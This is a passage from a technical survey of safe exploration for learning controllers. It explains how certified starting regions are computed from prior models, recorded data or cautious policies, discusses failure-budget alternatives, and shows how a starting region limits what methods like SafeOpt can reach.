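Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated racing car with four state variables and a simulated drone with six. The car had to follow a path around a track, and the drone had to fly a heart-shaped course in a constant wind. One competing method never updated its initial model. Another explored for a fixed time before attempting the task, 1,000 steps for the car and 500 for the drone. The researchers measured each method's accumulated distance from an ideal vehicle that knew the dynamics exactly.

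Over 10 random seeds, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much of this error as the competing methods, and the researchers observed no constraint violations in either task. Planning a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, less than the car's 60-millisecond time step, so the method could run in real time.

The simulations did not follow the theory exactly. The planner checked its plans against 15 sampled models. The theory requires stricter constraints to account for models the samples miss, but the researchers left these constraints out and adjusted the number of samples until the results were good. They also fixed each plan's inputs in advance instead of using feedback.

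The drone began with data from a grid over its entire permitted range of states and inputs. A real drone that could operate safely only near hover couldn't have collected these data by itself. The car's initial data came from near its starting state, which is closer to what a learner in a known safe region would have.

The drone's safe set was an ellipsoid around any state with zero velocity, so that every plan ended at low speed. This resembles SageMPC's set of steady states, with room added around each for disturbances and model error.

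## Computing the starting region from a prior model, data or an existing policy

Methods with a backup controller need an invariant set before they can start, and they mostly leave the engineer to find one. The engineer usually has only a rough model, a log of past operation, or a controller that works acceptably. Several researchers therefore compute the starting region from these instead of assuming it is given.

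Ahmadi and colleagues state the problem most explicitly. The engineer supplies the constraint set $\mathcal{X}$ and a set $\mathcal{F}_0$ of dynamics that could be the true ones. The learner has no input to choose, because the system either runs by itself or already includes a fixed controller. It decides only where to start each trial, and then observes $T$ steps. After $k$ trials, $\mathcal{F}_k$ contains the candidates that reproduce everything observed so far, and the *T-step safe set* is

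$$S_k^T = \{x : x, f(x), \dots, f^{(T)}(x) \in \mathcal{X} \text{ for every } f \in \mathcal{F}_k\},$$

where $f^{(T)}$ means applying $f$ $T$ times. Each new trial must start in the current safe set. Learning succeeds once the remaining candidates agree with the true dynamics, to a chosen accuracy, at every state that is truly safe for $T$ steps. Trials can only remove candidates, so the safe set never shrinks.

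The starting region $S_0^T$ can now be calculated from $\mathcal{F}_0$, but the engineer still has to vouch that the true dynamics are among the candidates.

### A system with one unknown number

Suppose the state is a single number that must satisfy $|x| \le 1$, and the dynamics are $x_{t+1} = a x_t$ with $a$ somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. One step can multiply the state by at most 1.5, so every start with $|x| \le 1/1.5 \approx 0.67$ is safe for one step. If the system starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.6, then $a$ must be 1.2, and the one-step safe set widens to $|x| \le 1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. The states between 0.67 and 0.83 were already safe, but the initial range of $a$ was too wide to prove it.

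If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05, a reading of 0.6 means $a$ could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, and the safe set widens only to 0.77. Ahmadi and colleagues show how to compute the one-step safe set exactly even with measurement errors and disturbances, as long as both have known bounds.

One-step safety is useful only if someone resets the system after the step. Without a reset, the trial from 0.5 would continue to 0.72 and 0.86 and break the constraint on its fourth step. The limit on permitted starts shrinks quickly for longer horizons, to 0.44 for two steps and 0.017 for ten. For an infinite horizon only $x = 0$ remains, because with $a = 1.5$ every other state grows until it leaves the constraint set. A trial from zero stays at zero whatever $a$ is, so the learner stays safe but learns nothing.

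A single trial could end this deadlock. If the one-step trial from 0.5 had ended at 0.4, the learner would know that $a = 0.8$, and every state with $|x| \le 1$ would be safe over an infinite horizon. The same prior knowledge can therefore be useless or sufficient, depending on whether the engineer can stop the system after one step.

### Learning a linear system in at most n trials

With $n$ state variables the linear case becomes $x_{t+1} = A x_t$, where $A$ is an unknown $n \times n$ matrix. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that linear inequalities describe both the constraint set, as $h_i^{\top} x \le b_i$, and the candidate matrices, for example as upper and lower limits on each entry. A start $x$ in the constraint set is then safe for one step if

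$$h_i^{\top} A x \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } A \in \mathcal{F}_k.$$

This is an infinite list of conditions, one for each candidate. But for a fixed $x$, finding the worst candidate is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear function under linear inequalities. Every linear program has a *dual*, a minimisation problem in which any valid solution gives an upper bound on the original maximum, and the best one gives the maximum itself. A computer therefore needs to find only one dual solution with a value of at most $b_i$ to prove that no candidate breaks the condition.

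In the scalar example, a proof that $ax \le 1$ for every $a$ between 0.5 and 1.5 consists of two non-negative numbers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ with

$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 = x, \qquad 1.5\mu_1 - 0.5\mu_2 \le 1.$$

The conditions suffice because $ax = \mu_1 a - \mu_2 a$, which is at most $1.5\mu_1 - 0.5\mu_2$. For $x = 2/3$, the choice $\mu_1 = 2/3$, $\mu_2 = 0$ works, and no proof exists for a larger $x$. The conditions are also linear in $x$, so one linear program can search for both a safe start and its proof. Each measurement adds another variable to the dual, which lets more starts be proved safe.

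The engineer can also assign a cost to each start. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. If only one candidate matrix remains, stop.
2. Use the linear program to find the cheapest safe start.
3. If this start is a linear combination of earlier ones, its outcome is already predictable. Mix in a small amount of a safe start that is not such a combination.
4. If every safe start is a combination of earlier ones, report that safe learning is impossible.
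5. Otherwise run the trial and discard the candidates that don't fit.

After $n$ linearly independent starts, the outcomes determine $A$ completely. A learner without a safety constraint would generally need $n$ trials too, so the constraint adds none. A report that safe learning is impossible is also conclusive, because the learner can then already predict the outcome of every safe start, so no further safe trial can remove a candidate for $A$ or enlarge the safe set. Longer trials wouldn't help, since a learner could collect the data from any safe $T$-step trial in one-step trials.

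Ahmadi and colleagues also give an example where learning works only if the learner uses each result to choose the next start. Two state variables must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of $A$ lie between 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entries between 0 and 1. At first the only safe start is $(1, 1)$, from which the next state can be anywhere between $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$. Suppose it is $(1, 2)$. This determines the first row of $A$ and leaves one unknown in the second. It also makes $(2, 1)$ a safe start, because the state after it must lie between $(2, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$. A trial from $(2, 1)$ then reveals the last unknown. A learner that had to choose all its starts in advance could only have repeated $(1, 1)$.

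In 100 random systems with four state variables, the algorithm recovered the dynamics in four trials every time. Its average total cost was −1.22, compared with −0.77 for a version that chose its starting points in advance (lower is better).

Some strong-sounding prior knowledge is useless here. For example, an engineer who knows only that $A$ has rank one can't certify any start except zero, because a rank-one matrix can send any other state anywhere. If the engineer also knows a limit on the size of $A$, they can compute the safe set. The framework also covers systems with an input, but only for one step. For these systems, the learner chooses an input along with each start and needs at most one extra trial per input variable. It must still be able to place the system in each state it chooses, which is easy in a simulator but hard with an aircraft.

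### Two steps and an infinite horizon

Safety over two steps depends on $A^2$, so the conditions are no longer linear in the unknown matrix. Ahmadi and colleagues can still describe the safe starts exactly if the candidate matrices form an ellipsoid, such as all matrices within a fixed distance of a nominal one. The calculation is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program in which some of the unknowns are matrices. Each trial now includes two transitions, so half as many trials, $\lceil n/2 \rceil$, are enough for almost every $A$. Ahmadi and colleagues don't expect an exact and efficient method for three or more steps.

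For an infinite horizon, the problem is NP-hard even when $A$ is known, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The method therefore computes a smaller region that is certain to be safe. A safe region can have nonzero volume only if no candidate for $A$ has an eigenvalue of magnitude greater than 1, which is why only zero was safe in the scalar example. The method has the slightly stricter requirement that every candidate be stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1 and applying it repeatedly shrinks every state toward zero. For almost every $A$, a single trial from a random start in the region is then enough to identify $A$.

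Unlike the robust invariant sets used with backup controllers, this region doesn't need a common Lyapunov function for all candidates. Take the two matrices

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ are each stable, but a system that alternated between them would grow by about 26% every two steps. A guarantee that allows the model to change from step to step must therefore rule out this pair. The real system uses the same matrix at every step, so a starting state is safe if it is safe under $A_1$ alone and under $A_2$ alone.

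Longer trials can also lower the cost of learning. For 100 random systems with two state variables, one-step learning took two trials and had an average cost of 3.53. Learning with two-step or infinite-step safety needed only one trial, with average costs of 1.95 and 2.02 respectively.

The framework extends to non-linear systems of the form $f(x) = Ax + g(x)$, where the engineer knows only a bound on the size of $g$. In one example with an infinite horizon, the region still had volume when $g(x)$ could be up to 4% of the size of $x$, but shrank to the origin at 6%. One of the candidate matrices shrinks some states by only 5% per step, so a $g(x)$ of 5.5% of the size of $x$ can make them grow instead. A modest error in the bound on $g$ can therefore determine whether the learner has any starting region.

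### Regions computed from recorded data

An engineer can use existing records from ordinary operation to compute a region when prior knowledge alone gives none. In the earlier system $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$, with $|w_t| \le 0.1$ and $|u_t| \le 0.5$, no interval around zero is robustly positively invariant if $a$ may be anywhere between 0.3 and 1.9. If a log contains one step that began at $x = 0.45$ with $u = -0.5$ and ended at 0.04, then $0.45a = 0.54 - w$, so $a$ lies between 0.98 and 1.42. With this range, the controller $u = -1.2x$ makes every interval $|x| \le r$ with $r$ between 0.13 and 0.41 invariant.

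A learner could have taken this measurement itself, since the step would have ended within 0.47 of zero. In the worst case, with $a = 1.9$, no controller could have guaranteed safety after that step, so the learner would have needed a reset.

For linear systems with several variables, the log can take the place of a model. Collect the recorded states in a matrix $X$, the inputs in $U$, the next states in $X^{+}$ and the unknown disturbances in $D$, so that $X^{+} = AX + BU + D$. If the recorded states and inputs varied enough, then for any controller $u = Kx$ there is a matrix $G$ with $XG = I$ and $UG = K$. This gives

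$$A + BK = (AX + BU)G = (X^{+} - D)G.$$

The right side contains neither $A$ nor $B$. An engineer can therefore test whether a set is invariant under the controller without estimating a model, provided the test holds for every $D$ within the assumed bounds. *Data-based guarantees of set invariance properties* (2019) is an early paper on such tests, and its results for noisy data were preliminary.

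*Direct Data-Driven Computation of Polytopic Robust Control Invariant Sets and State-Feedback Controllers* (Mejari and Gupta, 2023) computes the set and the controller together from a single recorded trajectory. The method chooses the largest set that its conditions allow, and in a numerical example this set was about as large as one computed from the exact matrices. The method removes much of the work that one like SafeMPC leaves to the engineer.

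Later work deals mainly with noise. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) covers four noise scenarios and produces sets that a predictive controller can use as safety margins around its planned path. It first describes all models consistent with the data. If this description is loose, the margins are wider than necessary and the controller has less room to plan. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets* (2026) skips the model description and extends the approach to systems where the controller cannot measure the full state.

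Non-linear systems are harder, but small data sets can be enough. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) computes a large invariant set for a simulated system with two state variables from only 30 recorded state-input pairs. The method needs a known bound on the disturbance, and the set it computes is smaller than the true maximal invariant set.

Strong, Kashani and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data*, compute an invariant set using only recorded transitions and a bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant of the system, which again includes a fixed controller. If the system moved from $x$ to $x^{+}$, every state within a distance $r$ of $x$ must move to within $Lr$ of $x^{+}$. Their algorithm divides the constraint set into cubes and uses the nearest recorded transition to bound where the states in each cube can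 move. It keeps a cube if its states can only move to cubes still in the set, and discards it if they are certain to leave those cubes. If neither holds, it splits the cube, or discards it if it is too small to split. Once no more cubes are split or discarded, the remaining cubes form an invariant set.

Suppose the unknown system is $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t$ on the range $|x| \le 1$, and the log contains transitions from 0.5 and −0.5. With $L = 0.8$, every state between 0 and 1 must move to a state between −0.15 and 0.65. The other half is symmetric, so the two records certify the whole range. With the more conservative $L = 1.6$, the first interval becomes −0.55 to 1.05, which extends beyond the constraint. Records from ±0.25 and ±0.75 would then be enough. In high dimensions, denser coverage requires far more data, because each split of a cube creates $2^n$ new ones. If the data are too sparse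 or $L$ is too large, the algorithm returns an empty set.

Strong and colleagues guarantee that a system starting in the set will never leave it. In *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that this requirement is often too strict for a system whose inner workings are unknown. They instead guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that at least a specified fraction of the states have an input that keeps the system in the set. This is a weak basis for exploration, because a small risk at each step adds up over a long run. A learner also doesn't visit states at random, so it may reach the states without such an input more often than their share of the set would suggest.

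### What simulators and demonstrations leave open

A region computed from a simulator is safe for the simulator. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories*, warn that the first trials on a real robot are risky even with a conservative policy that performed well and safely in simulation. To transfer the region, the engineer needs a bound on the difference between the two systems. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write this as

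$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{f : |f(x, u) - \mu_0(x, u)| \le \rho(x, u) \text{ for all } x, u\},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the simulator and $\rho$ bounds its error. In the scalar system with an input, a simulator with $a = 1.1$ and an error of at most $0.2|x|$ gives the range from 0.9 to 1.3, for which invariant intervals exist. If the error can be $0.8|x|$, the same simulator gives no region at all.

The engineer has to get $\rho$ from physical knowledge or from measurements on the real machine, since the simulator can't supply it, and $\rho$ must hold even where nobody has measured yet. A common substitute is to vary the simulator's parameters at random and train a controller that copes with all the variations. This covers errors in the varied parameters, but not necessarily effects that the simulator leaves out. For example, the simple car model that Wendl and colleagues use to train one of their policies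 leaves out the forces between tyres and road.

Recorded data come from the real system, but they cover only the conditions and behaviour in the log. Wendl and colleagues note that one can train a cautious controller on such data by penalising it for going where the data are sparse. They also list demonstrations as a possible source.

A safe demonstration shows that a state was safe for that demonstrator, who knew what to do next. Suppose a driver on a dry road brakes from 10 m/s and stops within 14 m. An engineer could add this state to the safe seed, but only if it is paired with the driver's braking. On a wet road the car may need 16.7 m, which would make the seed unsafe even if the learner brakes correctly. An engineer who uses demonstrations must therefore assume that conditions will stay the same and that the learner can reproduce the demonstrator's actions.

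### A cautious policy in place of a region

All these approaches compute a set of states, which becomes difficult for a robot with many joints or a camera. Wendl and colleagues start from a *prior policy* instead of such a set. This is an existing controller that is safe but performs poorly. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as the prior policy could still take over safely.

Safety here means keeping a cost within a budget. Each step incurs a cost $c(x, u) \ge 0$, for example 1 for entering a hazard zone, and the expected total over an episode may be at most $d$. Later costs count slightly less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. Before every action, SOOPER adds the cost already incurred to a pessimistic estimate $Q_n(x_t, u_t)$ of what will follow if the system takes the proposed action now and the prior policy controls it afterwards. The new policy may act only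 if

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{\tau} c(x_\tau, u_\tau) + \gamma^{t} Q_n(x_t, u_t) < d.$$

Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action.

The estimate $Q_n$ is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. Ignoring the discount, suppose the budget is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 15. The model predicts a further cost of 6, and the penalty adds 5. The total of 26 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. Once more data have reduced the penalty to 2, the total is 23 and SOOPER permits the same action.

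The prior policy must keep within the budget from the usual initial states under every model in $\mathcal{F}_0$. The theory also requires that its expected cost from any state be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This second condition is demanding because the new policy may hand over control in a state that the prior policy would never have reached on its own. For example, a policy that has only driven a car slowly within its lane may not be good at recovering from a skid. An engineer who can't specify a safe region therefore still has to judge how the prior policy behaves outside its normal range.

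Given such a policy, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the constraint holds in every episode of learning. They assume Gaussian disturbances, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics and a reset after each episode. The constraint limits expected cost, so an individual run may exceed the budget $d$. The theory also requires the best policy's expected cost to be strictly below $d$, which rules out a budget of zero. SOOPER therefore does not guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state, and Wendl and colleagues leave that stronger guarantee to future work.

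The new policy trains on simulated episodes in the learned model. An episode ends when the prior policy would have to take over, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point. The new policy therefore benefits from avoiding a takeover whenever it can safely do better by itself. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will reduce the penalty in $Q_n$.

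A second theorem bounds the cumulative regret, the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best safe policy. The bound is proportional to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the most information the data could provide. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode tends to zero. Many earlier methods explore the dynamics before attempting the task, and their guarantees cover only the final policy.

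### Experiments with prior policies

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics, then continued training with SOOPER on the correct dynamics. In five simulated tasks, including some with walking robots and a race car, SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget throughout learning and performed at least as well as every competing method that also met the constraint. It also stayed within the budget when swinging up a pole on a cart, a task in which the controller received only three grey images of 64 × 64 pixels at a time.

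The prior policy also helped with learning. In one test, a simulated robot had to find a target half the size of the one used to train the prior policy. Policies trained from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. A method that started from the prior policy and used simple braking as its backup met the constraint but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Braking keeps this robot safe but gives the learner no information about where the target is.

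SOOPER also ran on a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy was trained in a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and met the constraint throughout. Results were similar in a second version, where the prior policy came from about 25,000 recorded transitions, or ten minutes of driving. But these data were collected with the simulator-trained policy, so even this version depended on a simulator that was accurate enough for the first drive.

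In practice, SOOPER replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in their experiments, but the theorem requires error bounds that hold with high probability, and disagreement between networks doesn't guarantee such bounds. For the race car, the cost depended on the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, so a gentle touch added less cost than a fast collision, and the car could touch an obstacle and still stay within the budget.

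## Starting without a certified region

SOOPER limits the expected cost of violations. Some researchers go further and let the learner fail outright, provided that someone can repair or reset the machine afterwards. In their view, engineers who insist on a certified start often give up too much to get it.

*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) compares a learner that is allowed a limited number of failures to a child who falls off a bicycle a few times before learning to ride. Its industrial example is a drilling machine. A few bad settings may break drill bits, but the operator learns to drill faster.

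A certified start may also be unavailable. The scalar system with $a$ anywhere between 0.3 and 1.9 had no invariant interval, and a newly built robot has no log of past operation to narrow the range. Failures also provide information that safe data lack. SafeOpt can establish how far it can certify safety, but not where the unsafe region begins, and it can't cross an unsafe gap to reach a better region. *GoSafe* looks for such regions without permitting failures, whereas a learner that is allowed to fail can try a distant setting directly.

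Most practitioners don't use a certified start. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware with Bayesian optimization, the family of methods to which SafeOpt belongs. Plain Bayesian optimization, which has no safety rule, was enough for 57 of them, and only 16 used safe exploration. Stenger and colleagues note that engineers often use their expertise to choose the range of settings to search. Even without a safety rule, a well-chosen range can exclude most of the dangerous settings without certifying any as safe.

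### The critical set

Even a learner that may fail benefits from knowing which failures it needs to learn about. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) identifies these failures for a learner without a model of the dynamics. The learner has a nominal controller $\kappa$, which performs the task but may be unsafe, and looks for a constraint that makes this controller safe while changing it as little as possible.

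The *viable set* $\mathcal{Q}_V$ contains all state-input pairs whose next state lies in the viability kernel, so that the system can still avoid failure forever. Given a set $\mathcal{K}$ of allowed pairs, the constrained controller applies the allowed input closest to $\kappa(x)$. With perfect knowledge, $\mathcal{K}$ would be $\mathcal{Q}_V$, and the controller would apply the closest viable input, $u^*(x)$. The *critical set* contains the fatal inputs that are at least as close to the nominal one:

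$$\mathcal{Q}_{\text{crit}} = \{(x, u) \notin \mathcal{Q}_V : x \text{ is viable and } \|u - \kappa(x)\| \le \|u^*(x) - \kappa(x)\|\}.$$

Suppose the car with brakes of 4 m/s² is now 20 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and the controller chooses a new acceleration once a second. The nominal controller would hold the speed. To be able to stop in time, the car must brake at 0.86 m/s² or more during the next second, so $u^* = -0.86$. Any input above −0.86 m/s² is fatal, but only the fatal inputs up to 0.86 m/s² are critical. If the learner wrongly classifies accelerating at 2 m/s² as safe, no harm follows, because the controller will always choose −0.86 m/s² over it.

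Massiani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Suppose $\mathcal{K}$ is closed and contains the best safe input, $u^*(x)$, for every viable state $x$. Then the constrained controller behaves exactly as it would with the true viable set if and only if $\mathcal{K}$ contains no critical pair. The controller's chosen input is at least as close to the nominal one as $u^*(x)$, which was also allowed, so it is either viable or critical. If $\mathcal{K}$ contains no critical pair, the chosen input must be viable. Conversely, if $\mathcal{K}$ contains a critical pair, the input in that pair is at least as close to the nominal one as $u^*(x)$, so the controller could choose it instead.

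The learner therefore doesn't need a special exploration strategy. It can follow the constrained controller, and wherever the constraint wrongly allows a critical input, the controller will tend to choose that input, and the resulting failure will reveal the mistake. The theorem doesn't prove that failures are unavoidable, because a learner with a smoothness assumption can sometimes exclude a critical input using safe data from nearby. Without a model or such an assumption, the learner can distinguish a fatal input from a safe one only by its consequences.

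In a simulated system with one state variable and one input, the learner started from a cautious but uncertified estimate and failed four times in 20 episodes, the last time in episode 15. The resulting controller's inputs differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the input range, although the learned constraint underestimated the viable set by 43%. When a controller that acted at random replaced the nominal one, every fatal input became critical, and the learner had to recover almost the whole viable set.

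This analysis has two limitations. The critical set is defined for one nominal controller, so it changes when learning updates that controller, and Massiani and colleagues leave open how much extra data this requires. Their theory also treats failure as permanent, but their experiment resets the system to a working state after every failure.

### Spending a budget of failures

The 2020 method of Marco and colleagues can start without a safe setting. It sets a budget of failures in advance, allowing at most $B$ in $T$ trials. The learner models the objective and the constraints with Gaussian processes, which let it estimate the probability that a new setting is safe. It compares this estimate with a required probability $\rho_t$, which depends on how much of the budget remains.

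The method adjusts $\rho_t$ through $z_t = \Phi^{-1}(\rho_t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \frac{e_t}{b_t}\,(z_{\text{safe}} - z_t) + \frac{b_t}{2m_t}\,(z_{\text{risk}} - z_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last trial failed and 0 otherwise, $b_t$ is the number of failures still allowed, $m_t$ is the number of trials left, and $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{risk}}$ correspond to required probabilities of 99% and 1%. The second term raises the required probability after a failure, and the third slowly lowers it while more failures are allowed. For example, if the required probability is 10% with 50 trials left, a failure raises it to only 12% when 14 more failures are allowed, but to 69% when two are allowed and 99% when one is.

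When the requirement is above 50%, the learner chooses only among settings that meet it. Below 50%, it may try any setting, but it weights each setting's promise by its probability of being safe. The learner can exceed its failure budget, because after using it up, it continues with settings that have a 99% probability of being safe under the model. In 50 independent trials at that level, the chance of at least one more failure is about 40%.

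On a six-parameter test function, with 100 trials and 10 permitted failures, the method completed 90 safe trials on average. Two competing methods that ignored this limit completed 68 and 61, because they had to stop once they reached it. The method also found a better controller than both for a simulated pole on a cart, where 15 of 100 trials were allowed to fail.

### Robots that crash while learning

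When a robot crashes during a trial, the trial often yields no usable measurement. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem on a real four-legged robot that had to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps draw more current, and too much current makes the motors shut down in mid-jump, so the robot lands badly. Nobody knew the current limit beforehand. A failed jump provided only the label "failure", without the height and current measurements that a successful jump provided.

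Their statistical model combines both kinds of data. It assumes that the constraint value is below an unknown threshold for every success and above it for every failure, and it estimates the threshold and the constraint function together. The learner tuned four controller gains over 50 jumps and failed 10 times in one region of high gains. The best jump, in trial 26, used gains close to that region and reached 0.784 m, compared with 0.65 m after earlier manual tuning. The robot's body is 0.25 m above the ground at rest, so it rose about a third farther than it had after manual tuning. The estimated current limit was 112 amperes, and the best jump drew 104.

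This experiment supports the claim that failures are informative, because the best setting was near the limit and a cautious estimate of the limit might have excluded it. But the experiment had no fixed failure budget, and no safe method ran on the same robot. Marco and colleagues did compare their method with SafeOpt on a two-parameter benchmark with several separate safe regions. All of SafeOpt's trials were safe, but it never left the region where it started. Their method searched more widely, and about 21% of its trials failed.

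Later methods make the same trade-off. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) admits settings whose *upper* confidence bound is safe, on the grounds that in many applications even random search finds some safe settings. The rule guarantees that each trial is safe with a chosen probability $\alpha$. But the bound adds uncertainty to the prediction only if $\alpha$ is below one half. For a higher $\alpha$ it subtracts uncertainty, so the rule becomes cautious again.

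*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) describes a method that learns from a human driver, who says which of two settings feels better or reports a crash. The test robot was the Mini Wheelbot, a small self-balancing unicycle, and the learner started from fairly conservative settings. In 20 experiments on a figure-eight course, the driver reported four crashes, which involved unstable motion at the edges of the search range. In 20 experiments on a ramp, the driver reported three crashes, but none were physical. The driver used the label to reject settings that turned too slowly.

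*The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) describes a robot that is rugged enough to fall with little harm and can stand up from any position, so it resets itself after a failure. This design removes the need for a certified starting region.

### Claims of zero violation without a seed

A few methods are meant to avoid violations without the usual starting assumptions. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) requires neither an initial stabilising controller nor a simulator for testing actions. The system follows $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ is completely unknown. Near the boundary of the safe set, the method observes how fast the state is moving, compares this with the input it has just applied, and corrects the input.

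Suppose a single state variable must stay above zero. It has reached the boundary and is falling at 3 units per second under an input of 1. If $g$ is known to lie between 1 and 2, raising the input to 4 increases the rate by at least $1 \times 3$, which stops the fall. This doesn't require knowing $f$, only its effect a moment ago. Ray and colleagues also prove that information from a single instant would not be enough.

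The method instead requires prior knowledge of $g$. The engineer must know in which directions each input pushes the state, and must have bounds on how strongly. The inputs must also be able to push the state in any direction immediately. The car does not meet this condition, because the brakes change its speed immediately but its position only later. If the input has a limit, the method also cannot work for an arbitrary $f$, since the required correction may exceed that limit.

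Other work starts from a known safe policy instead of a region. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee zero violation with high probability if the learner knows a policy that satisfies the constraints with a margin, and knows that policy's costs. If the learner knows only the policy, it can run it repeatedly to estimate the costs, still without violations. If it knows neither, it must first search for such a policy. This search causes some violation, but the total stays below a constant no matter how many episodes follow.

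As with SOOPER, the constraints limit only expected costs, so "zero violation" is a weak guarantee. Before each episode, the algorithm chooses at random between its new policy and the known one, with a probability that keeps the average cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the known policy costs 15 and the new one might cost 30. The algorithm then runs the known policy a third of the time, since $\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 15 + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 30 = 25$. In the first episode, the new policy is to act completely at random. If an episode can cost at most 100, the algorithm chooses this policy with a probability of about 12%. That may be acceptable if the cost measures energy use, but not if it measures collisions.

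*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) relies on a known safe action instead of a certified region. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always gives a reward of zero. The method assumes that the policy works in familiar situations and that its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The learner tries the policy only where these assumptions limit the possible loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the learner can do no better than abstain each time, and it learns nothing from abstaining.

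A human can also supply the missing knowledge. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar states. The share of steps on which it asks tends to zero over time, but the mentor must be available and competent from the first step.

### When the first failure is the last

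Researchers who require a seed reply that bounding the number of failures doesn't help if the first one can't be undone. Liaw and Plaut formalize this argument in a model where a single loss can be arbitrarily large. They prove that a learner that tries the policy in the first round, whatever the situation, can have an infinite expected loss, which no later success can offset.

A falling failure rate doesn't resolve the objection either. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes the average chance of catastrophe per step from the total chance over the run. Suppose the risk at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. Over 1,000 steps, the average risk is below 1%, but the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is 1 in 1,001. If each failure destroys one drill bit, the learner will lose about six or seven, but if a failure ends the process, the learner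 almost certainly won't finish.

Marco and colleagues accept this point in their failure-budget paper. They restrict their method to applications that are not safety-critical and say that safety-critical ones, such as autonomous driving, need methods that allow no failures. The two sides disagree more about how many systems belong in each class than about which methods to use.

A failure is recoverable if someone can restore the system at limited cost and learning can then continue. For a rugged laboratory robot, a drilling machine or a motor with an automatic shutdown, a failure budget is usually the better choice, especially if the best settings may lie in a separate safe region. For a car in traffic, a patient receiving electrical stimulation or a reactor whose reaction can no longer be reversed, the learner needs a seed or equivalent knowledge. An expensive prototype falls in between,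 so the size of its failure budget depends on what the owner can afford to replace.

Whether a failure is recoverable also depends on the surroundings. If a light drone crashes into a net, the failure is recoverable, but it may not be if the drone falls on a crowd. One machine can face both kinds of failure at once, so an engineer could let the jumping robot exceed its current limit a few times while requiring a certified guarantee that it never lands on a bystander.

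## How the starting region limits what can be explored

A learner that must never fail can only move outwards from its starting region in steps certified as safe, and some safe settings may be unreachable this way. The starting region then determines the best result the learner can find, however long it runs.

### A safe region beyond a gap

Suppose a drone has to fly past a pole, and the only setting to tune is the sideways offset $x$ at which it passes. The pole stands at $x = 0$ and there are walls at $x = -2$ and $x = 3$. The drone's centre must stay at least 0.5 m from all of them, so its spare clearance is

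$$q(x) = \min(|x|,\; x + 2,\; 3 - x) - 0.5.$$

Offsets from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 2.5 are safe. The best offset on the left is −1, with 0.5 m to spare, and the best on the right is 1.5, with 1 m to spare. The engineer knows only that $x = -1$ is safe.

The clearance changes by at most 1 m per metre, so SafeOpt's expansion rule certifies every offset within $q(x)$ of a measured $x$. An exact measurement at −1 certifies −1.5 to −0.5. A measurement at −0.6 gives 0.1, which also reaches −0.5. No measurement on the left can certify an offset beyond −0.5, because $q(x)$ is never larger than the distance to the nearest unsafe offset. An unsafe gap only one centimetre wide would also stop the expansion. SafeOpt therefore reports −1 as the best offset, which fulfils its guarantee but gives the drone half the clearance available on the other side. The same limit applies in any number of dimensions.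 The rule certifies a ball around each measured setting, and since the whole ball is safe, it lies in the same connected safe region as its centre.

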